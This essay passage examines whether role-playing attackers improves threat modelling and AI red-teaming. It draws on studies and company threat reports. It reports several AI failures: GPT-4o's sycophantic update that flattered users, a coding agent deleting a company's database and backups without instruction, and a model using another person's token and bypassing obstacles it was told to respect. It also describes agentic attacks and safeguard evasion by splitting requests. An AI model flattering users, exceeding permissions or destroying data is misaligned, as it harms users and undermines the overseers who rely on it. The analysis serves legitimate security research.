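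On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct, but the team found only 36% of those that applied. A typical team listed about 21 real threats and 5 wrong ones, and missed about 39. The best team found 53 and missed 2, while the worst found 8 and missed 52, which fits the great variation the Carnegie Mellon researchers saw. In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. Their reports were 76% correct and covered 31% of the threats.

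The ten teams spent an average of 25 hours each, but the hours a team spent had no clear connection with how many correct threats it found. The students rated the steps as easy or normal in difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more, perhaps because they understood how big the job was. Denial of service had the most gaps, with teams overlooking almost three times as many threats as they found. That branch of the catalogue has 20 entries, and the researchers had the impression that the number overwhelmed people.

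STRIDE did seem to improve what the students thought about. The third-year teams wrote requirements for login and access both before and after using it. At first they assumed that users would log in somehow, but afterwards they also considered how customers could tell the real site from a scammer's copy and how to spot somebody guessing passwords. They did this without playing the scammer. But by then the teams had also spent many more hours with the system, and there was no comparison group that spent those hours without STRIDE.

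Later controlled experiments compared two versions of STRIDE, one that goes through the diagram element by element and another that goes interaction by interaction. In 2018, Tuma and Scandariato found a significant difference in recall, the share of applicable threats that a team identifies, but not in precision or correct threats per hour. Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the comparison with 45 master's students and a home monitoring system in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*. They again found no significant difference in precision or correct threats per hour, but they couldn't show that the versions were equivalent. They did not test recall, which is the measure closest to coverage and the one on which the versions had differed. Everyone in both experiments used a checklist, so the results are of little help in choosing between a checklist and an attacker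 role.

### Marking against the experts' list

In these studies, experts decided which threats counted as correct, and nobody checked whether the drone or the newspaper was later attacked. The scores therefore measure how closely students agreed with the experts' forecast.

The way threats are marked can favour either roles or checklists. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in STRIDE's own catalogue, applied to the system and came with a realistic description. That is fair in a study of STRIDE, but in a comparison with role-play, a real attack outside the catalogue would be marked incorrect. Mead acknowledges this problem in the Carnegie Mellon results, where threats outside the experts' set "may be false positives or just unusual". Some of the many false positives from Security Cards could be the best ideas in the study, or they could all be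 mistakes.

A company could run a better test fairly cheaply by having two groups analyse a real product with different methods before release, sealing both lists of threats, and comparing them with its incident reports three years later. It would have to allow for any threats it had fixed in the meantime.

### Whether engineers can think like attackers

Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, thought it was a mistake to tell people to think like an attacker. In a 2008 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *Think Like An Attacker?*, he wrote that most people "have no clue how to do it". They don't know what matters to attackers or how attackers spend their days. He compared it to telling people to think like a professional chef, when most of them don't know how to plan a menu or cook a hundred dinners in an hour. He thought a university might teach the skill in a term,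 but that repeating the advice makes people feel stupid without making them any better. He wanted engineers to start from the design of their own software, which they do know. Microsoft had announced a new process built on that idea the day before, so he was also defending his employer's product.

John Kelsey, a former security consultant, disagreed in the comments. He wrote that designers usually like their systems and spend their time thinking of reasons attacks would fail. He had often found major flaws just by sitting with a designer and asking questions as someone who wanted to break in. Many of the flaws came out the second or third time he asked "why can't I do X?" The designers often had all the information they needed but had missed the flaws because they weren't looking for them.

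I think Kelsey and Shostack describe different benefits. Kelsey's questions require an attacker's aim, which a designer can adopt in an afternoon. With that aim, the café owner could find the unlocked kitchen window. But she would need the knowledge that Shostack says people lack to predict which burglar will come, or whether he would prefer the till. Kelsey agreed that engineers have to study attackers' tools, and he suspected that the full attacker's mindset was more a talent than a skill.

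Personas are one answer to Shostack, because they replace "an attacker" with somebody whose motives and skills the engineer can read about. Cleland-Huang (2014), in *How Well Do You Know Your Personae Non Gratae?*, complains that people often analyse security cursorily and so write generic requirements. Mead's example of a persona is Mike, a contractor who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a local authority, which then turned him down for a job. He steals a control computer and radio gear from his old employer, switches off the alarms and floods the parks with sewage, hoping it will look like a malfunction. Mead based him on Vitek Boden, whom an Australian court convicted over sewage releases in Maroochy Shire in 2000. An engineer who reads about Mike learns that the attacker may own the same equipment she does, which she might not have guessed otherwise.

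But Mike is useful because he is based on Boden's case. The student who invented the world-famous hacker had no such case and could draw only on what students already believe about hackers. Giving an attacker a name and a job title without evidence is still only role thinking, and the psychology experiments give little reason to expect much from that. Such a persona can also mislead. Critics of the method told the Carnegie Mellon researchers' story of a team that picks a foreign government as its attacker, prepares for a sophisticated attack, and forgets that a government may start with the easiest way in.

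Knowing about potential victims may provide some of the same benefit as playing the attacker. Sim, Hugenberg and colleagues created an exercise to teach computer security students about marginalised and vulnerable people, and found that it made the students more likely to consider threats they might otherwise have missed. The café owner can consider the threat of a violent ex-husband by remembering that some of her customers have one, without having to imagine how he thinks.

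### Threat modelling at New York's cyber command

One field study did follow what happened in real attacks. In *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling to 25 people at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. The group made up 37% of its staff, and none of them had applied such a method before.

The method was Center of Gravity, which comes from military planning. Each person finds the one asset that everything else in their job depends on, lists what it needs to keep working, and asks what could take each of those things away and who or what could exploit that. It combines both approaches by starting from one's own system, as STRIDE does, and then looking at it from the adversary's side. One manager came away with a test for any new defence: "If the adversary doesn't care, then it's all just fluff." But the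 method gives every threat the same motive, so nobody plays a particular attacker.

Participants took an hour's class that used the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* as a practice case. Each then applied the method to their own work in a session that took 37 minutes on average. Together they came up with 147 defensive measures. They said about a third of these were new and another third improved on something the agency already did.

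The researchers then checked the logs for 120 days:

- The agency put 1,331 new sensors on computers it had not been monitoring, and these picked up 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical.
- It required a second login step on 80 accounts, which stopped attackers from taking over five accounts with special privileges.
- It invited outside researchers to attack a web service for 24 hours, and they found three unknown flaws.

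These benefits are real, and no other study in this area shows anything like them, but they are weaker evidence of foresight. The staff predicted that unwatched computers were dangerous, but they didn't predict the 541 attacks, which were logged by a sensor that records whatever arrives. Seventeen people found the three flaws by actually attacking the server. The study also had no comparison group, so any method that gave staff two hours to think about their defences, including an ordinary checklist, might have led to the same second login step, which is standard advice.

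Stevens and colleagues point out that the agency already followed the official rules and best practices, yet still hadn't taken these simple precautions. The exercise may have worked mainly by getting people to act on what they already partly knew. Within a week, six participants had turned a meeting-room wall into a board of urgent priorities, and after 30 days, 21 of the 25 said they had put at least one of their own measures into practice. That is much better uptake than the airport red team ever got, possibly because the people who found the weaknesses could also fix them.

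### Trials on AI systems

Recent work on AI systems mostly compares checklists with other checklists. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three AI-specific threat-modeling methods on a German company's product, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports for them. The product is similar to the café owner's assistant but larger, with three components that use a language model. They marked the results against the OWASP Top 10, a list of language-model risks that security practitioners maintain. One of the ten risks didn't apply to this product.

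| Risk on the OWASP list | STRIDE-based method | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (such as hidden instructions) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoned data or models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running up huge computing costs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weaknesses in outside suppliers' software | No | No | No |
| Careless handling of the model's output | No | No | No |
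| Too much power to act | No | No | No |
| Leaks of the system's own instructions | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Found | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The STRIDE-based method would have missed Callum's hidden line about the milk. All three methods missed the risk of giving a system too much power to act, the first concern with an assistant that sends messages unasked. A team that had only read the OWASP list would have considered all nine risks. However, the researchers tested only one system and didn't count unclear matches.

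Seven of the company's developers read a report of the results. They rated all three methods lowest on threats that arise from how people and the system work together, though the two methods that explicitly consider who the attacker might be scored slightly higher there. This is very weak evidence for roles, because it comes from only seven people, who hadn't used the methods themselves.

Researchers can adapt the old categories to AI. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) redefines tampering to include contaminated training data, and elevation of privilege to include jailbreaking. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) builds on an analysis of a healthcare assistant that combined STRIDE with the OWASP list and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. The combined analysis included conventional attacks on the platform, attacks on the model, and attacks through conversation. But somebody has to discover an attack before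 anyone can add it to a list, and even a catalogue as large as ATT&CK has gaps.

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) tested personas directly by having a language model rewrite test prompts as, for example, a political strategist or a yoga instructor. The rewritten prompts drew unsafe answers from other models more often than prompts from a leading automated method without personas, and were about as varied. The size of the gain depended on the persona. Eleven industry practitioners then wrote their own personas and worked on prompts with the tool's help. They found its suggestions useful when they were stuck, even if they didn't follow them.

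The practitioners were more reluctant to escalate harmful content when they wrote a persona as "I" than when they wrote one as "he" or "she". If this holds more widely, people who fully take on an attacker's role may hold back more than people who describe the attacker from outside, and a red team could try writing "he would" instead of "I would". The automated test counted unsafe answers, so it didn't measure who would look for them.

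## Did red teams foresee how AI is misused?

Companies that run AI models monitor accounts and can spot some of the people seeking unsafe answers. They ban accounts that break their rules, and since 2024 several have published descriptions of what the people behind those accounts were doing. Comparing these descriptions with what developers expected before release gives a rough test of their foresight.

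### The propagandist OpenAI had in mind

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting outside developers build products on GPT-3, then its main language model. It had studied misuse, especially propaganda campaigns, since it worked on a 2018 report about malicious uses of AI. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reviews what happened after that release.

OpenAI first focused its rules and detection systems on the misuse it anticipated, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its code-writing model. It then caught hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including writing spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had not identified some of these uses in advance, and had identified others but underestimated how common they would be.

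A red cell starts by asking what an adversary wants to achieve, a question that doesn't fit the racist fantasies well. Someone amusing himself at home has no plan or target, and may not know that anyone sees him as an adversary. The spammer is a more conventional adversary, and a team that had played small-time criminals as well as foreign governments might have thought of him.

OpenAI worried that propagandists would use GPT-3 to write long misleading articles, as people had done by hand in earlier influence operations, so it limited the length of the text the model could produce. It later ran a pilot study of longer texts and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. By 2022 OpenAI had come to believe that short posts could be the greater risk, because they can draw attention to existing misleading content.

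The picture of propagandists came from real cases, which is usually a good way to build a persona. But those propagandists worked when every sentence took somebody a few minutes to write. A machine that writes a thousand comments as easily as one changes what is worth writing, and a persona based on old cases can preserve habits that the new tool makes pointless. It is impossible to know whether playing a propagandist would have exposed the mistake. OpenAI attributed its expectations to "internal and external research" and did not mention role-play.

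The original fears look better founded now than they did in 2022. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian network that had ChatGPT write batches of short comments for accounts on X and Telegram. But an Iranian group was found in October 2026 to have placed almost 100 long articles under invented journalists' names, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Hackers have also used AI to develop malware. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking and found that 560 had used its model Claude to develop malware.

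So the dangers OpenAI first prepared for were real, but it misjudged their timing and relative importance. As a result, it was slower to deal with some misuse for which it had no clear policy, a delay OpenAI admits.

### What testers expected of GPT-4 and DALL-E 2

Developers record many of their expectations in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and known risks. For the *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test the model before release. They found that it could write realistic phishing emails if the user supplied background on the target. One expert used it in an ordinary phishing workflow to draft emails to a company's employees. The experts also found that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor. GPT-4 was much less useful for breaking into computers. It could save research time for people trying to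 build a weapon, mostly those without scientific training, but access to it wasn't enough to let them build one.

OpenAI previewed DALL-E 2, an image generator, in April 2022. In its system card for the model, OpenAI treated harassment and exploitation of individuals as a main concern, particularly because users could alter part of an uploaded photograph.

Most of these findings concern what a model could do, and the experts rarely had to predict who would use the ability, how often or when.

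| Misuse | Expected | Observed by late 2026 | Verdict | Where the expectation came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | GPT-4 can draft convincing phishing emails | Romance, investment and fake-lawyer scams, and dating apps full of AI personas | Right about persuasive messages, but missed the office work behind them | Partly from a specialist who worked as a phisher would |
| Influence operations | GPT-4 can rival human propagandists | Fake news sites, think tanks and commenters, often with small audiences | Right about the use, too impressed by the writing | Red teaming, but nobody outside can tell whether testers played propagandists |
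| Sexual deepfakes | Users could alter photographs to harass or exploit people | Sexualised images of real people in their millions | Right, but the abuse was already common | Unknown, though past cases were enough |
| Cyberattacks | GPT-4 adds little to existing tools for breaking in | AI agents carry out many stages of some break-ins | Right about GPT-4, out of date within three years | Security specialists who tried the model on attackers' tasks |
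| Biological misuse | GPT-4 would mostly help people without scientific training | No published attack, but some worrying research by working scientists | Too early to score | Experts who questioned the model; role-play came in later studies |

A more generous way to score the GPT-4 card is to count broad categories. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and Anthropic objects to rivals who do it covertly. The GPT-4 card deals with five of the seven areas (71%), or six (86%) if its warning that the model could help identify individuals counts as surveillance. That seems high for a document more than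 three years older.

However, the card's categories are so broad that almost any misuse would fit one of them. For example, it has a section on conventional and unconventional weapons, and Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen developing guidance software for rockets and missiles. The case fits the category, but its details would have been hard to predict from the words "conventional weapons". The group ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

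GPT-4's testers clearly missed distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. A checklist would have done better, because MITRE's ATLAS catalogue already listed the technique when GPT-4 came out. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to copy the reasoning of Google's Gemini model, and Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges with Claude over about three months to the Chinese company Alibaba. The adversary in these cases is a competitor with engineers and a budget. Distillation mainly hurts the developer, though, and the testers' job was to look for harm to everyone else.

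### Sexual deepfakes and the value of old news

Anyone assessing an image generator in 2022 could have predicted from news reports that people would use it to make sexual deepfakes, without imagining themselves as an abuser. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos in 2017. Two years later, the security company Deeptrace searched for deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic.

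OpenAI acted on the risk, and by July 2022 DALL-E 2 was rejecting uploads that contained realistic faces. Other companies had the same warning but made different choices. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

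That was a failure of uptake, much like airport screening before 2001, since the warning was available to anyone who read the news.

### Scams and propaganda as office work

GPT-4's testers came closer to acting out fraud than any other misuse. They were right that criminals would want fluent, persuasive messages, but the threat reports show that criminals also want many other things from AI.

In early 2026, OpenAI broke up a scam that very likely ran from Cambodia. The gang advertised a dating service to Indonesian men on social media. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent the men to Telegram, where staff pressed them to pay for a series of "missions" and then demanded one last large sum. All this fits what the testers expected. But the gang also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, analyse the accounts, and write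 daily reports estimating how much money to take from each victim.

A second group in OpenAI's report posed as law firms that could recover money lost to earlier scams. It used ChatGPT mostly for translation. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to another Cambodian operation, which combined romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation.

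In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, OpenAI exposed Russians who ran a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny, they used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the centre's published work seems to have been original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

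OpenAI had noticed the general pattern a year earlier. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described criminals adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it.

Red teams naturally picture the moment when a criminal meets a victim, because that is where the harm happens. They probably don't picture the criminal doing paperwork, though it may take up more of his time. Paperwork matters to defenders because it can expose an operation. A request to translate a message looks innocent, but a status report may name the victims and staff and describe the plan.

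A fuller role-play, with different people playing the scammers, the supervisor and the victims, might have revealed this, because the scammers would soon have needed to tell the supervisor how things were going. This is a guess, and neither system card describes such an exercise. It is based on the experiments on disputes, in which players did better when they had somebody to answer to.

The expectation that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists has a different weakness. It compares the model's writing with a person's, but reaching an audience turned out to be harder than writing. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and it attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign that created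 an elaborate fake think tank, with a "sovereignty" index that favored Russia, but reached relatively small audiences. Anthropic disrupted a company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia using about a thousand fake accounts, and found no sign that its material had spread to real communities.

There are exceptions, such as the fake research centre in Latin America, which OpenAI gave its first Category 5 rating on a scale of one to six for how far a campaign spreads. Anthropic also found individuals using Claude to write for Russian state media, which already had an audience. A tester working alone with GPT-4 could judge its prose but not whether anyone would read it.

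One of the frauds shows why planning as a particular actor can work better than probing for bad outputs. A Chinese studio built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with AI personas that it advertised as human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The studio also hired real people, about one for every three personas, to make video calls and reassure anyone who grew suspicious. Its instructions to Claude resembled an ordinary companion app's, and no single conversation revealed the payments or the deception. A tester looking for forbidden answers would have seen only flirting, while someone who had to plan the studio's business would have quickly found the fraud because the whole business depended on it.

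### The attack that ATT&CK doesn't list

The study of banned hackers comes closest to a large test of a checklist against real AI misuse. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic summarised the activity of accounts that the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, then matched the actions to ATT&CK. The resulting 13,873 observations covered all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, which are broad goals such as getting into a system or avoiding detection, and 482 of the narrower techniques beneath them.

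Every observation matched an entry, but this doesn't show that the checklist is complete. Anthropic chose these 832 accounts from a larger set because it had enough detail to match them to ATT&CK. Its analysts were also looking for ATT&CK techniques when they read the summaries, so an action with no entry was unlikely to be recorded.

Guru and colleagues found that ATT&CK has no entry for an AI system that directs an attack largely on its own. They noticed the gap when they looked at the most dangerous case, a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. The campaign broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries and scored 100 out of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale. The attackers used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16 but about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The difference was that they had connected Claude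 to ordinary hacking tools so that it could run a tool, read the result and decide what to try next, with little human involvement.

A checklist can therefore include every step of an attack but omit what makes the attack dangerous. The same could be true of any catalogue that people expand one technique at a time.

The security specialists who red-teamed GPT-4 concluded that it did not improve on existing tools for scouting a target, exploiting weaknesses or moving around a network. It made things up and could process only a limited amount of text at once. Their conclusion was probably right, but it applied only to the model they tested.

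Another group tested something closer to the later attack. Testers from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, gave an early GPT-4 a simple program that let it run code and hand work to copies of itself. The tasks they gave it included a phishing attack on a particular person. They wanted to know whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found that it couldn't. So testers had already tried having an AI system run an attack in 2023, but they were worried about what the system might do on its own, not about spies using it.

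This points to a limit on role-play with new technology. People who play attackers using today's model will plan attacks that are possible with that model, but defences against later attacks may take years to build. A red cell could try to address this by having a skilled hacker in another room play next year's model, answering the attackers' requests as a much better system might. The exercise would then show what attackers would ask such a system to do.

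The method spread quickly, and by September 2026 Anthropic had seen it in every class of attacker it investigated. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security software could detect its malware, then rewrite and rebuild the malware until it went undetected. Suspected members of the criminal collective ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

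The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their year to 56% in the second, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Most hackers still used Claude to prepare. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had entered, and those 54 had higher risk scores than average. A team that has to choose which attackers to play could start with this group.

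### Red cells with and without a language model

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a controlled experiment at the research institute RAND, a way to check a forecast without waiting for real attacks. Red cells played attackers and planned a biological attack, some with the help of a language model and some without.

RAND's study used 12 cells of three researchers and four scenarios. The attackers in the scenarios were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction that wanted to destabilise a region, and a private military company. In each scenario, one cell could use only the internet, while the other two also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. RAND assigned the cells at random. Each cell had seven weeks, and each researcher could work up to 80 hours.

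Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan's feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The expert with the lowest score explained it first, then the one with the highest, and after a discussion they all scored the plan again.

Cells with a language model scored 3.30 on average, and those without scored 3.52. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. There were also too few cells to rule out a modest benefit, since the published scores are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. None of the plans was good enough for a real attacker to carry out.

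The people in a cell seemed to matter more than their tools. RAND added two cells of people with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Both had a model to help them, and they came last and third from last out of 15. A cell of people skilled at jailbreaking came first, but its biology score came mainly from careful reading of published research. Also, only four experts marked its plan, and they did not hold the discussion that had lowered the other cells' scores by more than half a point on average.

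Every cell played an attacker, so the experiment measured the effect of a language model but not of role-play. To test role-play, researchers could give every cell the same model and randomly assign some to play attackers and others to work through a checklist. Even trained researchers may not stay in role, though. One RAND cell used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of its scenario.

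Later trials of "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives someone, were larger, and their results depended on the task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews several of them. In an OpenAI test with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet, too small to distinguish from chance.

Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran the largest planning trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how 527 people with limited training planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Each read a one-page profile of the attacker, covering his life story, motives and path to extremism, to help them take his perspective. Some had an unreleased model from the start, some had only public sources,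 and some planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts marked the plans without knowing who had used the model.

The researchers had decided beforehand that a material improvement had to be statistically significant, be at least a tenth of the scale, and appear in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four areas. Most red teams' warnings get a much weaker response than this one did. Amazon changed the model's training and filters, repeated the test, and found that the model no longer crossed the threshold.

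Written plans don't show whether people can do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to work on harmless tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. Nobody played an attacker in this study. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), though the group with language models tended to get further through the steps. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

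The results differ for biology tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a test with long written answers, where novices with and without access scored about the same. Chan and colleagues also cite researchers who think these studies understate the danger, because hands-on skill matters less than people assume and newer models can guide a user more accurately.

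Developers have also begun to change what they compare a new model against. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices planned with a new model, Beam, and ten with Kimi K3, a rival model. The trial was a test of whether Beam adds to the risk from models already available. That is sensible to check before a release, but 20 people are too few to settle it, and the difference was not statistically significant. If every developer compares its model with the last one, each increase in risk may look small while the total keeps growing.

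The attackers in these exercises don't resemble the people in the only detailed cases that a developer has published. Anthropic describes five users or groups whose work could support biological weapons. All were working scientists, and most had links to state institutions or programmes. They used Claude to draft grant applications, analyse data and plan experiments, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant harm. Playing RAND's cult or Amazon's lone extremist is poor preparation for dealing with a virologist whose every question might have a good medical reason.

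The lone extremist may be missing from the reports because he doesn't exist, but he may also be using a model that nobody monitors, or the filters may be stopping him. Anthropic designed its biological filter to keep novices away from known weapons, so in two of the five cases the filter let most of the scientists' work through. Since the filter was designed around an imagined attacker, it is no surprise that the attackers who got through were different.

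### What the companies can't see

All of this evidence comes from companies reporting on their own customers, and they can report only what they detect. Some people run models on their own computers, where no developer monitors their use. In a case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

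The misuse a company sees also depends on its products. Anthropic's seven areas don't include sexual deepfakes, probably because its model doesn't generate images. Someone who relied on that report alone would miss one of the most common abuses of AI.

Companies build filters for the misuse they anticipate, and those filters find it. OpenAI could not look for medical spam properly until it had encountered it. The share of misuse that experts foresaw will therefore look higher than it really is, because unforeseen misuse is harder to notice and may not have a name yet. Attackers can also split a job into requests that look innocent. Anthropic's safeguards refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but Anthropic found that they worked less well when the user spread the work over many small sessions.

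The published cases are also a selection. Anthropic states that its examples are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Such cases can show that a kind of misuse happens, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens. Figures for the damage often come from the criminals, who may be exaggerating to impress their bosses. The Cambodian dating gang's messages implied hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either number.

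Companies also have an interest in what their threat reports say, because the reports advertise their vigilance and can support commercial or political arguments. Anthropic uses its biology cases to argue for offering the most advanced abilities only to verified users, and it accuses its competitors in the section on distillation. The reported facts may still be right, but outsiders can't inspect the conversations to check them.

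Companies gave different accounts of AI misuse in late 2025. In October, OpenAI saw no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive abilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no breakthrough by state-backed hackers or propagandists in the last three months of the year. In November, Anthropic exposed a largely autonomous espionage campaign that used Claude. The attackers may have preferred Claude, or the companies may disagree about what counts as a breakthrough. A red team that had predicted AI-run espionage would have looked right by Anthropic's account and wrong by the other two.

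Records from outside the industry would help, such as police complaints, victim surveys and the files of companies that respond to computer break-ins. They would include harm from models that nobody monitors, although victims often can't tell whether AI was involved.

The records also rarely show how testers arrived at their forecasts. Apart from the phishing test, hardly any of the correct expectations can be traced to a person playing an attacker, because a system card usually gives the finding without explaining how a tester thought of it. Developers could fix this by having testers note beside each predicted misuse whether it came from playing a role, from a list, from a past case or from trying things at random. After two or three years of threat reports, the company would know which of these methods had been worth the time.

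## Can an attacker's role reveal failures that nobody intends?

A red team that plays a scammer can work backwards from the scammer's goal. This method doesn't work for accidents, such as an AI assistant booking two parties at the same café table, because nobody is trying to cause them.

An attacker also chooses when to act and takes the easiest way in, whereas accidents come from ordinary use, repeated millions of times in conditions that nobody chose. A team looking for clever tricks may never test ordinary use. But the same weakness can allow both attacks and accidents. The café's unlocked kitchen window can let in rain as well as burglars, so a friend who plays the burglar may also help the owner prevent water damage. Three well-documented failures give some idea of how often this might help.

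### The update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

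OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes its usual checks before a release. Staff run standard tests of maths, coding and personality. Experienced colleagues chat with the model at length, which the company calls "vibe checks". The safety tests that can block a release mostly cover harm by a malicious user. A small number of users then try the new version. OpenAI also uses red teams for its most advanced models and for risky new products, but it doesn't mention one for the sycophantic update.

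The new version of GPT-4o did well on the standard tests, and trial users liked it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its written rules for the model discourage it. Yet the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and had not told its testers to look for it. It weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the new version.

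Playing a malicious user would have done little to reveal the model's flattery, because the flattery hurt people who meant no harm. The user trial couldn't expose it either, because the trial measured people's approval and flattery pleases people. OpenAI thinks users' approval may also have contributed to the fault. It had added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on, which probably weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own.

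A tester could have played an ordinary person instead, as Microsoft's red team sometimes does. A tester who spent an hour playing a man convinced that his colleagues were plotting against him would probably have noticed the problem. But someone first had to think of that role, and OpenAI admits that it had not focused primarily on people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Even so, the company already had the idea and a vague warning, and the failure was mostly that it didn't act on them. It has since promised to let such unease block a release, even when the metrics look good.

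### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, an AI system that runs commands by itself, deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

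In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of an AI agent that deleted a database while trying to fix something unrelated. Nobody had told it to delete anything. The agent found an access token, which works as a password for software, on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers narrower ones. People who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by software took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and has since extended the 48-hour window to software requests.

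Anthropic had come close to predicting the accident. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, published two months earlier, describes what happened when Anthropic staff used the model for everyday work. When one employee asked the model to submit some code and it wasn't logged in, it found and used a token that it knew belonged to someone else. On another occasion it destroyed changes that a user had already made.

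Anthropic also graded the model on more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, some of which involved deleting stored data, and found it more consistently cautious than its predecessor. In a separate test, where the model used a computer through its on-screen windows and buttons, it often worked around obstacles in ways nobody had approved, even when told not to. Anthropic judged that none of this was serious enough to affect the release.

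Testers had therefore seen the model take other people's keys, and had checked whether it would wipe data. The accident combined the two, but also required a customer's token with unrestricted access and a provider that allowed instant deletion. Such a combination is hard to spot in a list of separate behaviours, particularly when parts of it belong to other companies.

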